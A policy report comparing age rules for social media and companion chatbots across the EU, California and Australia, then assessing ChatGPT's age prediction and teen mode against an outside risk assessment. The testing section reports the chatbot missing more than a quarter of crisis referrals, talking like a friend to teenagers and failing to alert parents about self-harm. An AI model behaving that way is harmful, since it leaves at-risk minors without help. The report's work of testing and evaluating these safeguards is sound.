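Age is easier to check than susceptibility, and most people accept that children need extra protection. But age is a crude marker of susceptibility, since many adults report less resistance to their friends' influence than the average 14-year-old does. Age rules don't protect those adults, and they restrict many teenagers who are not easily influenced.

The main rules differ in what they restrict:

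| Place | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Platforms must give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and may not show them advertisements based on profiling | The AI Act bans harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age |
| California | Platforms need a parent's consent to show known minors an "addictive feed" based on their data | Companion chatbots must remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI |
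| Australia | Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts | Industry codes require services, including companion chatbots, to keep minors away from material such as pornography |

The EU's social media rules come from Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on that article include a recommendation that feeds for minors rely more on what users say they want and less on what they watch. The article also says that platforms need not process extra personal data to work out who is a minor, so its aim of protecting minors conflicts with its protection of privacy. EU law sets no common minimum age for social media. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent, but its resolution has no legal force.

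California's chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It combines an age-based rule with a requirement that operators of companion chatbots have a procedure for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025, saying it could amount to a ban on minors' use of such chatbots. This is the loss-of-benefit objection, since some minors use chatbots to study or to get advice they can't get elsewhere. The state's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, was written to go further from January 2027, when platforms would have to establish users' ages instead of acting only on what they already know.

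Australia's minimum age for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no fines. Parents can't consent to an exception. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator said platforms had restricted access to about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children stayed off social media or benefited from doing so. Children can still watch many videos without an account, and then the platform can't apply any settings for minors.

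### How well age prediction and teen modes work

Many children give a false age when they sign up, so some companies now estimate users' ages. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it was introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The system uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, and the age they gave. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra restrictions.

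Age prediction makes mistakes in both directions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system placed some adults in teen mode, and that they were unhappy about having to give up privacy to get out. They can prove their age with a selfie, according to The Decoder. Predictions can also change, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account may move into teen mode after its owner has used the adult version. Complaints don't show how common such errors are, but even a low rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system wrongly flags 2 per cent, 18 million adults will get the teenage version.

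In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. These include a study mode, reminders to take breaks, and alerts to parents who have linked their accounts. OpenAI's rules for the model also forbid it from suggesting to minors that it has feelings for them.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, tested these promises. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children's use of media. Its testers tried a set of prompts on ChatGPT before the launch and repeated them on the same kinds of accounts afterwards, more than 4,000 prompts in total. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

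ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it missed more than a quarter of the times it should have referred a user to crisis support, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as one. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert. In one conversation described in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a tester posing as a 13-year-old said that she had cut herself and wanted to go deeper. After 15 minutes, her parent's account had received no alert. Other conversations lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert.

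Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. This may be meant to reduce false alarms, since serious danger is rare and alerts based on one conversation could often be wrong. But waiting for weeks of evidence would leave out a child who opens an account during a crisis.

OpenAI disputed the findings, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. The institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode, but parental controls could still have been incomplete. That could explain the missing alerts, but not the missed crisis referrals or the friendly manner, which don't depend on a parent's settings. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, but this evidently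 didn't soften its verdict here.

The institute also created accounts registered to adults and used them over many days. None moved into teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Testers may differ from real teenagers in the behaviour the prediction system looks for, such as when they log on, so the test doesn't measure the system's error rate. But a system that doesn't act on a direct statement of age will miss some children whom a person would recognise.

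All these tests measured ChatGPT's behavior, not its effects on the teenagers who use it. A teen mode could pass every test without making users less dependent on the chatbot, or fail several and still help them. OpenAI introduced the new features to teen accounts gradually. If it chose the order at random, comparing accounts that received the features early with those that received them later could show whether the features changed how teenagers used the chatbot, and which teenagers they helped most.
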